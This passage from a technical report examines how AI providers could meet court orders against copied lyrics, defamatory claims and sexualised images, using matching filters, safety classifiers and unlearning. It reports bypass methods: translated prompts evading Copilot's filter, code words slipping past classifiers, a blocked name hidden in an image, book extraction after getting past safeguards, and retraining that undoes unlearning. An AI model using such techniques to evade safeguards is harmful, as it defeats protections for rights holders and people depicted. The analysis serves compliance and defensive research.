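| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0 |
| R-CAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| Anchored decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, whose design assumes two equally good models.

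He et al. also offer a mathematical guarantee, which might appeal to a provider that has to convince a court. But Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, shows that the guarantee can fail to rule out copying. The safe model gives a passage $x$ a tiny probability $p_s(x)$, and the passage's surprisal is $S = -\ln p_s(x)$. For a typical 50-token stretch of a protected book, $S$ is about 160. If the total budget $K$ is at least $S$, the guarantee allows the model to produce the passage every time. He et al.'s setting allows 3 units per token, or 600 for a 200-token answer, which is more than the surprisal of any of the 758 protected passages Vijayavallabh tested.

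The guarantee fails, but the measured reduction in copying is still valid. A much smaller budget of 0.5 per token does limit the chance of generating a typical 50-token stretch, but only to 63%, and in the main test the answers were no better than the safe model's own. Vijayavallabh proposes generating several answers with the safe model and choosing the best. Choosing among 64 makes any passage at most 64 times as likely as before, which is still negligible for a typical protected stretch. However, this takes about 22 times as much computing as anchored decoding, and the answers can only be as good as the safe model allows.

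For an order that covers nine songs, a list of text windows is simpler than combining models and does not change unrelated answers. Combining models makes more sense when the order covers a large and changing catalogue.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has one of the best-known matching filters. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) reports that since June 2022, developers have been able to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces and line breaks. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, and typically finds a match for less than 1% of suggestions. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code published elsewhere.

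A filter that blocks only matches of 150 characters or more would not satisfy the Munich order. The shortest passage that LG München I protected has 15 words, which would have to average ten characters each to reach that length.

Ippolito and colleagues found that the filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous square-root routine from the video game *Quake*. When they translated the names in the prompt into French, Copilot produced the same routine with French names. In other tests, Copilot's output passed the filter without any such change to the prompt, because it differed from the original in capitalization or contained small mistakes.

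The filter can also block routine work. *Disabled "Suggestions Matching Public Code"*, a guide by individual developer samqbush, recommends asking for a pom.xml (a standard configuration file) in parts rather than all at once when the filter is on.

GitHub (2023) later introduced an alternative to blocking that shows the user where matching code appears and under which licence. This is useful for code, which people are often allowed to copy if they follow the licence, but it would not satisfy an order that forbids the output. GitHub also notes that some Copilot products don't support blocking, so a provider under an order would have to check each product.

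### Names blocked in ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the chat then ended and the user had to start another. 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt had the same effect, as did typing it backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it. IFLScience reported that "David Meyer" did not trigger the error.

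Five other names triggered the error, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Edwards (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the output. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person on the list. ChatGPT had falsely said that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was in fact a whistleblower. He threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI then added the filter, according to TechSpot. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* described such blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats.

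The filter stopped the false statement about Hood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that Hood had exposed wrongdoing. It affected other people with the same names as well. Many people are called David Mayer, and reporters could not tell which one the block was for. OpenAI had removed that name from the filter by early December.

Edwards also described how outsiders could exploit the filter. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image, without the user knowing why. Someone could presumably put a blocked name on a web page to keep ChatGPT from summarising the page.

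Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, noted that the block on the name applied only to OpenAI's consumer apps, not its API. If a court had ordered OpenAI to stop its models from making the false claim, API customers could still have received it despite the block. Blocking only the false claim, rather than every answer containing the name, requires software that classifies text by its meaning.

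### How much book text deployed models still produce

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, with the providers' safeguards in place. They tried to extract the text of 13 older books, 11 of them still under US copyright. Their measure counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so it leaves out short quotations and plot summaries. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

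| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of obtaining the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words, many times the length of a song. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of three other books, including George Orwell's *1984*. Most other runs yielded 10% or less, and the researchers could not extract one of the 13 books from any model. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training and extracted none of it.

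These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported the run that produced the most text. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request. That difference could matter to a court deciding whether the user provoked the output.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of matching filters. Google's system sometimes stopped with a message about a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material, but the study doesn't show whether these books were on any provider's list. A filter built for the lyrics of nine named songs could do much better than these figures suggest.

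The researchers told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their procedure still worked on some of the systems after the 90 days. The models are now more than a year old, but a later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), found the same underlying problem. It reported that after further training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, including single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

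## Classifiers that judge whether an output is banned

A matching filter needs a list of banned content, and for many orders nobody can write that list. xAI can't store every sexual image Grok might make of a real person, or every way of saying that taxpayers fund the campaign organisation Campact. xAI can instead use a classifier, which compares each request or answer with a description of what the order forbids. Like a matching filter, a classifier can stop banned outputs but can't remove a copy stored in the model.

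### Training from written rules

Anthropic built classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that listed forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. A language model with no refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each item. The researchers added translated and reworded copies, and versions containing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They then trained a language model to tell forbidden examples from permitted ones.

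xAI's rules for the Hamburg injunction would forbid the claim about Campact in any wording. They would permit a denial of the claim, an accurate account of Campact's funding, and a news report about the injunction. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content is essential for limiting over-blocking. Such a list would matter a great deal here because a denial can differ from the banned claim by one word.

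The classifier for answers gives a score between 0 and 1 after every token. Let $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted, and let $p_t$ be the score after $t$ tokens. Training mainly minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, y \ln p_t + (1-y) \ln (1-p_t) \,\right]$$

As in refusal training, a confident mistake adds far more to the total loss than a confident correct score. The loss is summed over every token, so the classifier learns to predict from an answer's opening words whether the full answer will be banned. The software can then stop the answer early.

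### The score and the threshold

A classifier's score depends on the mix of banned and permitted examples in its training data. Suppose half of those examples were banned, and nine out of ten examples with a score of 0.9 were banned. On a live service where only 1 in 100,000 outputs is banned, only about 1 in 11,000 outputs with that score would be banned. A provider therefore can't treat 0.9 as "90% certain to breach the order". It has to pick a threshold, block everything above it, and measure how often it blocks permitted outputs and how often it lets banned ones through.

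Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the ones that stopped the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on wrongful refusals. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They accepted the misses that remained within those limits. Under an order that allows no misses, a developer would instead have to choose a threshold that catches every banned output and accept the resulting wrongful refusals, which can far outnumber the banned outputs when those are rare.

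Suppose a service gets 100 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 a day, would produce a banned output. A classifier that catches 99% of these lets 10 through. If it also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, it stops about 100,000 of them, and only about 1 in 100 of its blocks is correct. The table shows what happens when the provider moves the classifier's threshold. It assumes that the scores of banned and harmless requests follow two normal curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real scores.

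| Banned outputs caught | Missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1,800 | About 1 in 3 |
| 95% | 50 | 8,100 | About 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 4.5 million | About 1 in 4,500 |

Cutting misses from ten a day to one adds 900,000 refusals. Under a daily penalty like the one in Amsterdam, an average of one miss a day would still put the provider in breach on most days. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

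Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The classifier it added before Fable 5's return stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

### Where the classifier sits

Like a matching filter, a classifier can check the request, the finished answer, or the answer as the model writes it. The last option works only if the software stops the answer at once, because a claim as short as the one about Campact would fit into ten tokens. During tests of Anthropic's prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

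Classifiers that check the request and the answer separately can miss banned content expressed in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who persuaded the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Similarly, a user could tell Grok to call Campact "the blue house" and then ask who pays for the blue house. The answer would contain the banned claim only when read together with the request.

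Anthropic's fix was a single classifier that checks the request together with the answer as it is generated. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is less than half the rate, although two cases are weak evidence. The new design needed 50% more computation than the old one.

To cut this cost, the researchers put a cheap check in front. It is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes anyway for each token:

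$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ stands for those internal numbers at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high, the software sends the exchange to a stronger classifier and combines the two scores. A high rate of false alarms from the probe is acceptable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier.

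The training also averages the probe's output over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. This suits long weapons instructions, but a short false statement might end before the average rises enough to stop it. A provider under an order about a single claim would need to test whether the probe catches such short statements.

### Anthropic's results

The table combines figures from both papers with those in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers.

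| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of traffic |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more | About 1% more |

The attack results can't be compared directly, because the 2025 figure comes from an automated test and the 2026 figure from human testers. Much of the drop in refusals also came from changes other than the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of system for comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that. Even a rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals a day on a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

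A strict threshold can make a classifier refuse too much. The 2025 project's early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot.

A court would probably count failures more strictly than Anthropic did. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a serious weakness only if one jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That threshold makes sense if the danger is a complete recipe, but a single sentence making a false claim about Campact breaches the Hamburg injunction. A system could repeat that claim thousands of times without failing a test of this kind.

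### Images and video

Image services can check the user's words, any uploaded photograph and the finished picture. OpenAI measured these layers for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, using prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules. The model made 3,112 images, of which 685 broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of the 685, and the image check 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, missing 27. If their errors were independent, they would have missed only about 20, so a picture that one check misses is somewhat more likely to be missed by the other.

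The checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden images when the model reasoned before drawing, compared with 3.9% when it did not. But the model also produced far fewer forbidden images when it reasoned first, so the share of all images that were forbidden and got through was almost the same in both modes, at 0.84% and 0.87%. A court that asks for a classifier's miss rate should therefore also ask how often the model produces banned outputs.

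OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for sexual content. With the two newer models, 0.52% and 1.04% of hostile prompts led to a forbidden picture that the checks did not stop, compared with 2.07% for the older model. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four pictures from 193 prompts, and OpenAI notes that the differences are not statistically significant. A sample that small can't show whether a service complies with an order that allows no errors.

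OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, for sexual prompts involving a real person's likeness, the checks stopped 98.4% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. That wrongful-block rate is 24 times the one in the example above. The prompts came from people trying to break the system, so ordinary users would probably see fewer wrongful blocks.

A provider also has to cover every format its product can make. On 14 January 2026, X announced measures to stop its Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Two days later, according to a Guardian article quoted by the Amsterdam District Court, reporters could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis.

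### Retrying until a checker accepts the answer

Blocking an answer leaves the user with nothing, even if the model could have given a lawful one. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has the model try again instead. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how well it avoids a forbidden subject. If the score is too low, the main model receives the second model's reasons and writes a new answer. The weights never change, so this is a form of filtering, despite the word "unlearning" in the paper's title.

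The method needs a limit on the number of tries. To set it, the researchers take $m$ sample prompts and count how many tries each one needs before the checker accepts an answer. They sort these counts and choose the one at position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the failure rate they will tolerate. With 99 prompts and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th count. If new prompts are like the sample, a new one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it will need no more tries than this at least 90% of the time. This technique, conformal prediction, gives the guarantee

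$$P(\text{the checker accepts the answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

without any assumption about how the model works.

The guarantee assumes that the sample prompts and the new ones come independently from the same source. Someone who keeps searching for prompts that produce banned output breaks this assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average failure rate across prompts, so one particular question could fail every time. Guaranteeing a low failure rate requires a large sample, and for a rate of 1 in 1,000 the provider needs at least 999 prompts.

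The checker can be wrong too. If it misjudges the final answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the guarantee falls to $1 - \alpha - \varepsilon$. But each retry can give the checker another bad answer to wrongly accept. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and the model produces 20 of them in a row, the checker has an 18% chance of accepting at least one, assuming its errors are independent. So the provider has to measure $\varepsilon$ on the whole process's final answers, because testing the checker on single answers would underestimate it.

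In experiments with a target of 90%, the share of acceptable answers ranged from 80.7% to 96.4%. The share fell below the target in seven of 14 tests, six times by two points or less. In about 2.9% of cases on one set of questions, an answer passed the checker but failed a check by a different model. Some of these answers leaked the information in the model's written reasoning, and others were false. Under an order like Campact's, a made-up replacement could be a new false statement about the same organisation.

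Answers that the classifier accepts can still reveal banned information. One model was told to disclose nothing about J.K. Rowling, then asked when the first Harry Potter book came out. It needed 21 tries to produce an accepted answer, which still placed the book in "the latter half of the 1990s".

The method preserved other abilities well, and its answers on unrelated subjects scored about as high as those from competing methods. Its main drawback is slower responses. When 1% of requests concerned the forbidden subject, the average response time rose from 1.12 to 1.38 seconds, which works out to about 26 extra seconds for each affected request.

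When the tries run out, the published procedure returns the best answer so far, even if the checker rejected it. A provider under an order should return a refusal instead. Every answer would then have passed the checker, so a banned answer would get through only if the checker wrongly accepted it, and $\alpha$ would limit the share of these requests that end in refusal.

### Facts that the output does not show

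Even a classifier that read every output perfectly would make some errors, because whether an output is banned often depends on facts outside the picture or text. The Amsterdam order, for example, covers people who live in the Netherlands and have not expressly consented, and two identical images can differ on both points. The classifier therefore has to rely on a proxy, a visible sign that usually accompanies the legal fact.

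| Legal fact | Possible proxy | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user says the person agreed | The user lies |
| Age | How old the person looks | A 17-year-old looks 20 |
| Residence in the Netherlands | The user's location | A user in Belgium uploads a photograph of someone in Utrecht |
| Licence to use a song | The customer's account has a licence on record | The licence has expired or covers other songs |
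| Truth of a claim | The court has found the claim false | The facts change after the judgment |

More training can't remove these errors. Suppose Grok receives 10,000 requests to undress someone in a photograph, and the person has consented in 500 of them. If nothing in the request or the picture distinguishes those 500, a classifier that blocks every request blocks 500 lawful images, and one that allows every request lets through 9,500 banned ones. Blocking only some of the requests would stop fewer lawful images than blocking them all, but would let through more banned ones.

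Once a court has ruled on a claim, the classifier only has to recognise the claim, and does not have to check whether it is true. But if Campact later accepted a public grant, the banned claim would become true, and the classifier would keep blocking it until xAI changed the classifier. xAI might first need the court to lift the injunction.

Sometimes the prompt states the missing fact, but the system fails to act on it. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters tested Grok after X had announced its restrictions. Grok still made some sexualised images when the reporters warned that the person shown did not consent. This failure was avoidable because blocking a request that includes such a warning requires no guess about the outside world.

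### Proof, broader blocking or accepted errors

A provider can ask for proof of consent instead of guessing whether someone consented. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their likeness. But opting in to appear in videos doesn't establish consent to appear naked, and the EU ban requires explicit consent to the particular material. OpenAI also kept running its classifiers against non-consensual nudity on cameo videos.

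Proof is harder to get for strangers. To apply the Amsterdam order only to Dutch residents, xAI would have to find out who is in each photograph and where that person lives. Collecting this information would itself be intrusive, and most people in uploaded photographs have no account through which xAI could ask them.

A developer can avoid judging whether each output is banned by blocking the whole category. Offlimits (2026), which won the Amsterdam case, argues that xAI may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where victims live. Blocking the function would prevent few lawful uses, mainly pictures made with consent, and Grok could still edit photographs in other ways.

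Other categories contain far more lawful use. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it could not yet separate dangerous research from ordinary science. Its chatbot sent blocked questions to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Its score across all subjects fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An overall average can therefore hide a severe collateral loss for one group of users.

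A provider can start with a broad block and narrow it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its rules to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. These changes cut the biology requests it diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The work took until August, but Fable 5 was available for other subjects in the meantime. A provider facing a short deadline could do the same, but it would block some lawful requests until it narrowed the block.

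The remaining option is to accept some errors, which the EU ban may allow but the Amsterdam order does not. For sexual images of real people, blocking the whole category is therefore safer unless the provider can obtain real proof of consent. Blocking the whole category would make little sense for the Campact claim, because refusing every question about Campact would also suppress the correct answer about its funding. A narrow classifier that occasionally fails does less damage in that case, and xAI would have to correct each miss as soon as someone reported it.

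## Unlearning: changing the weights of a trained model

Unlearning changes a model's weights to make it forget particular material, called the forget set. With the nine lyrics as the forget set, it might satisfy the part of the Munich injunction that forbids copies of them inside OpenAI's models, which none of the methods described so far can do. It also takes little compute, between a minute and about an hour on a single graphics processor for the fairly small models that researchers use.

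### Exact and approximate unlearning

The standard of comparison is a model retrained without the forget set. Chance plays a part in training, for example in the order in which the software goes through the documents, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, $A(D)$ the random result of training on $D$, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call unlearning exact if

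$$U(A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f)$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same distribution, and $D \setminus D_f$ is the training data without the forget set. Giving the same answers to a limited set of prompts is not enough. A model could pass a thousand questions about "Atemlos" and still differ from one that never saw the song.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close. Some methods come with a mathematical bound on the difference, but Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of these for models that sort inputs into categories, and that they don't transfer easily to generative AI. For language models, approximate unlearning usually means further training with no guarantee, followed by tests.

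### Lowering the probability of a memorised line

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each text more likely, and gradient ascent makes the texts in the forget set less likely. To limit the damage to everything else, researchers usually add a second term and minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \in D_f}\left[\log P(y)\right] + \lambda L_r$$

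The first term is the average log-probability of the texts to forget. The second, $L_r$, is computed on a retain set, a sample of other texts that the model should still handle well. It can be the ordinary training loss on those texts or a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a model has memorised a line of 20 tokens, and gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. It then produces the whole line 12% of the time. This example ignores the retain set and assumes that each update acts directly on the two tokens' scores. If $p$ is the probability of the memorised token, one step of gradient ascent shrinks the gap between the scores by $2\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 5$, the first step shrinks the gap from 2.2 to 1.2, which lowers $p$ to 0.77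 and the chance of the whole line to 0.5%. A second step lowers $p$ to 0.25 and the chance of the whole line to less than one in a trillion.

The model now practically never produces the line, but the steps keep getting bigger because $1-p$ grows as $p$ falls. In a real model, each step also changes weights that help produce other German sentences. If training continues too long, the model stops working altogether, a failure that *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls catastrophic collapse.

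Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, a better one and a worse one, by keeping only the worse answers and putting the forget set in their place. It minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}\right)\right]$$

where $P_0$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. The effect is to multiply each gradient-ascent step by $2\sigma(\beta r)$, where $r = \log(P/P_0)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less likely. The table continues the example with $\beta = 0.1$.

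| Steps taken | Probability per token, gradient ascent | Probability per token, NPO | NPO's factor for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

NPO barely changes the weights after the third step. This protects the rest of the model, but it leaves each memorised token with a probability of about 8%, which may be far higher than in a model that was never trained on the song.

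*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) uses an explicit stopping rule instead. Its method, MASC, stops training once few enough of the memorised tokens still dominate their closest alternatives. If at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the $T$ tokens in a line each have a probability of at most $\rho$, the chance of an exact copy is at most $\rho^{(1-\alpha)T}$. For 20 tokens, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is at most one in 65,536. The bound applies to exact copying from a given prompt. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover reworded text, which the Munich injunction does cover.

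### Redirecting activations and editing a single fact

A method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the next token. The researcher picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, text from the forget set always leads to roughly the same meaningless activations:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

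Here $h$ is the changed model's activations, $h_0$ is the original model's activations, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $c$ sets how far to push the activations. When the model processes a text it was trained to forget, the later layers receive noise instead of the information they need. In *SoK*, Ren and colleagues class this as suppression because traces of the material can remain elsewhere in the model.

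Editing changes one stored association. Suppose Grok had learned in training that taxpayers fund Campact. At some layer with weights $W$, the words "Campact is funded by" produce an input vector $k$, and the layer's output $Wk$ steers the model towards "taxpayers". ROME, a well-known editing method, works out an output $v$ that would lead to a different answer and replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

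where $C$ summarises the inputs that the layer normally receives. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, and inputs unlike $k$ change little.

Editing suits an order like the one Campact won, provided the model learned the claim in training rather than from a web search. It is poorly suited to song lyrics, because a 300-word lyric consists of hundreds of links from one word to the next. Even for a single fact, Xu and colleagues count an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested whether the old association still influences the model.

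### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers still report their results in the terms set by two benchmarks from 2024. The first, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers trained models on this material and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers knew exactly where a model had learned about them, and could train a comparison model without that material.

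TOFU gives two scores. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model treats true and false answers about the forgotten authors the same way the comparison model does. Model utility measures performance on the other invented authors, on real authors and on facts about the world. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried made the model forget effectively.

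TOFU simulates the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Maini and colleagues question what it would mean for a model to forget a pop star who appears in documents all over the web. A hit song such as "Atemlos" is much closer to the pop star's case.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, trained on real texts (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels). It used six criteria, based on what text owners and model providers want. The owner of a text wants the model not to copy it, know its contents, or reveal that it was in the training data. The provider wants the model to stay useful, even when the forget set is large or requests keep coming. The table shows results for the news articles. All columns except privacy leakage measure overlap with the original text or the correct answer, from 0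 to 100.

| Model | Copying of forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
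| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changed probabilities | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The retrained model scores 20.8 for copying articles it has never seen, because any two news stories share some words. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that unlearning succeeded. Gradient ascent and NPO scored zero, but they damaged the model so much that it could no longer answer questions about other articles either. The version of NPO in the last row kept about four-fifths of the model's knowledge of other articles but still copied more than the retrained model.

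The privacy column shows whether an outsider could tell that the articles had been in the training data, by comparing the probability the model assigns to them with the probability it assigns to similar articles it was not trained on. A large negative score means that the probability of the forgotten articles is still too high, and a large positive score means that it is now unusually low, which also reveals that they were in the training data. Only gradient ascent used alone scored close to zero, but the resulting model was useless. This leakage could be serious for someone who wants a medical record forgotten. It hardly matters for the nine songs, because the Munich court has already found publicly that OpenAI's models contained them.

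### Results from 2025 and 2026

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested older methods and their own on MUSE, again with models that have 7 billion weights. SimNPO, which appears in the table, is a variant of NPO that adjusts for the length of the text and drops the comparison with the original model.

| Model | Copying, Harry Potter | Related knowledge kept | Copying, news | Other news knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
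| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 69.1 | 57.3 | 54.9 |
| Retrained | 14.5 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 55.3 |
| NPO, with penalty | 0.0 | 67.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 60.8 | 27.2 | 42.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 47.8 | 8.0 | 37.0 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 65.3 | 1.1 | 23.1 |

For Harry Potter, both MASC and NPO with a penalty stopped nearly all copying and kept almost everything the models knew from a fan website about the books. On news, MASC stopped the copying but removed more than half of the knowledge the models were meant to keep, probably because the forgotten and retained articles are the same kind of text, whereas a novel reads very differently from a fan website.

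Results depend heavily on the settings used. NPO with the same kind of penalty kept a score of 67.7 on the Harry Potter material here, but only 44.6 in Lee and colleagues' tests two years earlier. A court told that a method failed in a published study should ask how the researchers tuned it.

On TOFU, MASC's answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the correct ones about as little as a retrained model's did, and MASC did not reduce the model's utility. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined forgetting and usefulness score of 0.97 out of 1, against 0.64 for NPO, for removing 1% of TOFU from a model with 3 billion weights.

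The largest models in these studies are probably many times smaller than those behind leading chatbots, though providers rarely publish the size of their models. *RepSelect* (2026) covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has about 16 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Di Gennaro and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes is somewhat encouraging. The larger models memorised more to begin with, but unlearning worked about as well on them as on the smaller ones, and they stayed more useful afterwards.

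The benchmarks also differ from a real order in how the model learned the material. Researchers usually add the forget set in a short round of extra training just before removing it. A famous lyric may have appeared on thousands of web pages throughout a commercial model's training, which could make it harder to remove. On the other hand, nine lyrics total only a few thousand words, compared with 800,000 tokens for the news articles in MUSE. Lee and colleagues found that larger forget sets did more damage to the model.

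A model that no longer copies text exactly may still fail to satisfy a copyright order. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) examines unlearning under EU copyright law, using models trained on English and Dutch stories. The unlearning method NPO reduced exact matches to zero, but the outputs still resembled the originals in features such as the fictional world. The paper concludes that unlearning reduces the risk of infringement but does not guarantee compliance.

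### How forgotten material comes back

Brief further training can restore much of what a model seemed to have forgotten. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, trained unlearned models on 20 examples from TOFU's forget set, then tested them on the rest. Every unlearning method they tested lost much of its effect. Training on data outside the forget set can also restore knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had cut a model's accuracy on questions about biological weapons from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five samples of material the model was supposed to keep brought its accuracy back to 62.4%.

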